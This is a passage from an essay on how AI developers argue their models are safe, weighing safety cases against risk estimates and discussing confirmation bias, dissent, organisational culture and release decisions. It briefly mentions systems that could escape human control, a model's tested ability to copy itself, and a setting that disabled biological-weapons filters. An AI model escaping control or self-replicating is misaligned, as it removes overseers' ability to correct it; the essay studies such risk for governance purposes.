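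Leveson's criticism applies to reviewers as well as writers. In a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae reported her view that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging it. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the specialists who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a later thread on the same list, saw no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. The contributor knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation.

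These are the impressions of experienced people, not measurements. Hobbs (2015) warns more strongly, in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, such as that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they consider the objection about confirmation bias credible.

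*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) interprets Leveson's charge of confirmation bias as a claim that regulators are more likely to pass an unsafe system based on a safety case than when they check that engineers have taken specific precautions. AI regulators don't have a tested list of precautions to check. Without a safety case, they would probably rely on some other document from the same company, written by people with similar reasons to be optimistic.

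Calling the document a risk report may not help much. A reader of Redwood Research's proposal doubted that the name would make researchers more willing to write about extreme dangers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives that doubt some support, because it counted a missing survey answer in the company's favour. Bias tends to produce this kind of error, though a single case doesn't prove bias.

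Written dissent, which OpenAI's guidelines now require for training runs, addresses the problem more directly because it gives someone the job of finding what the authors missed. It works only if the dissenter can see the evidence the authors left out, including tests they ran and did not report. In the example above, a dissenter who saw only the successful test would have little to object to. Registering the tests in advance and reporting every result would help more, and would also better inform the dissent.

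Outsiders have less reason to protect the company, but they also know less about it. Redwood Research proposes that, ideally, independent people would write the report from inside the company, with the same access as employees. It acknowledges that colleagues might trust these people less and tell them less, and that at the companies with stronger safety teams, outsiders without conflicts of interest are not obviously better than employees. A reasonable compromise is to have both an internal dissent and an external review, and to publish the developer's answers to each.

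### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson's broader objection is that accidents often come from interactions between parts that each work as intended, and from how organisations manage them. Fault trees can miss such accidents because analysts build the trees from failures, and a safety case can miss them if its author argues only that each component is safe.

For example, a setting turned off the biological-weapons filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The setting worked as designed, but using it there was dangerous.

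Organisations can also become less safe while their documents stay the same. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. It also warns about leaders who are not really committed to safety and companies that lack procedures for managing change or don't follow them. It reports that management's commitment to safety is the most important factor distinguishing organisations with high accident rates from those with low ones.

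A safety case can include claims about who may change a setting and who has to approve it, and a probabilistic risk assessment can include human error. But numbers for organisational failures are hard to justify. An analyst can count how often a pump fails to start, but not how often a company's leaders lose interest in safety. Feakins and colleagues criticise Hilton and others for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable AI systems. They think these arguments probably matter more for powerful models, because a developer that does not fully understand its model depends more on staff noticing and reporting problems.

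Leveson's critique identifies scenarios that both methods tend to miss, but an analysis of interactions can also be incomplete. Such an analysis can show that a dangerous interaction is possible without showing how likely it is, and whoever decides on a deployment still needs to know whether the remaining danger is low enough.

### If neither method is enough

For a system that could escape human control, nobody has yet produced a well-founded probability of disaster or a safety case with high assurance. A developer can wait, deploy more narrowly, or go ahead and accept that the risk is unknown.

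Delay is useful if it produces better evidence. Greenblatt estimates that AI assistance might add the equivalent of six years of safety research before AI overtakes top human experts, but about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety arguments of their own. Greenblatt also thinks that a company pausing alone until it could make a strong safety case would have to wait many years and would lose its ability to compete. For this reason, and because the more responsible companies can use their models to reduce the danger from others, Greenblatt thinks they probably should not pause alone. Most companies probably consider themselves responsible, so most could use this argument to justify not pausing.

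A pause that applied to every company would avoid this problem. Tegmark thinks that if several companies calculated the Compton constant and agreed on the result, this would create the political will for global safety rules. In July 2026 he told Democracy Now! that researchers from competing companies had written a letter asking for "brakes", so they could slow down if necessary.

Narrower deployment makes both methods easier to apply. A developer could release a model only to vetted users, without internet access, for tasks whose results people can check. The safety case would then cover a specific setting, and the risk assessment would include fewer scenarios. But a narrow release doesn't remove the risks of using the model inside the company. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The developer also has to keep the restrictions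 in place despite commercial pressure to remove them.

If the developer goes ahead, it can at least work out how low the risk would have to be. Suppose that releasing a model a year early would save 1,000 lives, that a catastrophe would kill a billion people, and that a year's further work would remove the risk (all invented figures). Counting only expected deaths, an early release is better if

$$p < \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \text{one in a million}$$

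If credible estimates of $p$ range from one in 100 million to one in 1,000, they do not settle the question. But someone who gives the highest estimate even a 1 percent chance of being right should expect at least 10,000 deaths from an early release, ten times the lives saved. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the 1 percent is another invented probability, and that calculations like this can justify almost any restriction if the imagined disaster is large enough. They recommend policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible. A way to withdraw a model quickly would qualify, but when the choice is between releasing a model and withholding it, there may be no option that is best in both cases.

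Admitting uncertainty does not by itself make a decision more careful. Häggström points out that OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI released the model anyway. An admission has more practical effect if the developer also commits to a response, for example by naming the findings that would make it withdraw the model and the person who could order the withdrawal.

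The people at risk also have a claim to be consulted. Häggström accepts that the medical rule of informed consent cannot apply directly, because giving every person a veto would stop any technology that affected everyone. Häggström argues instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it.
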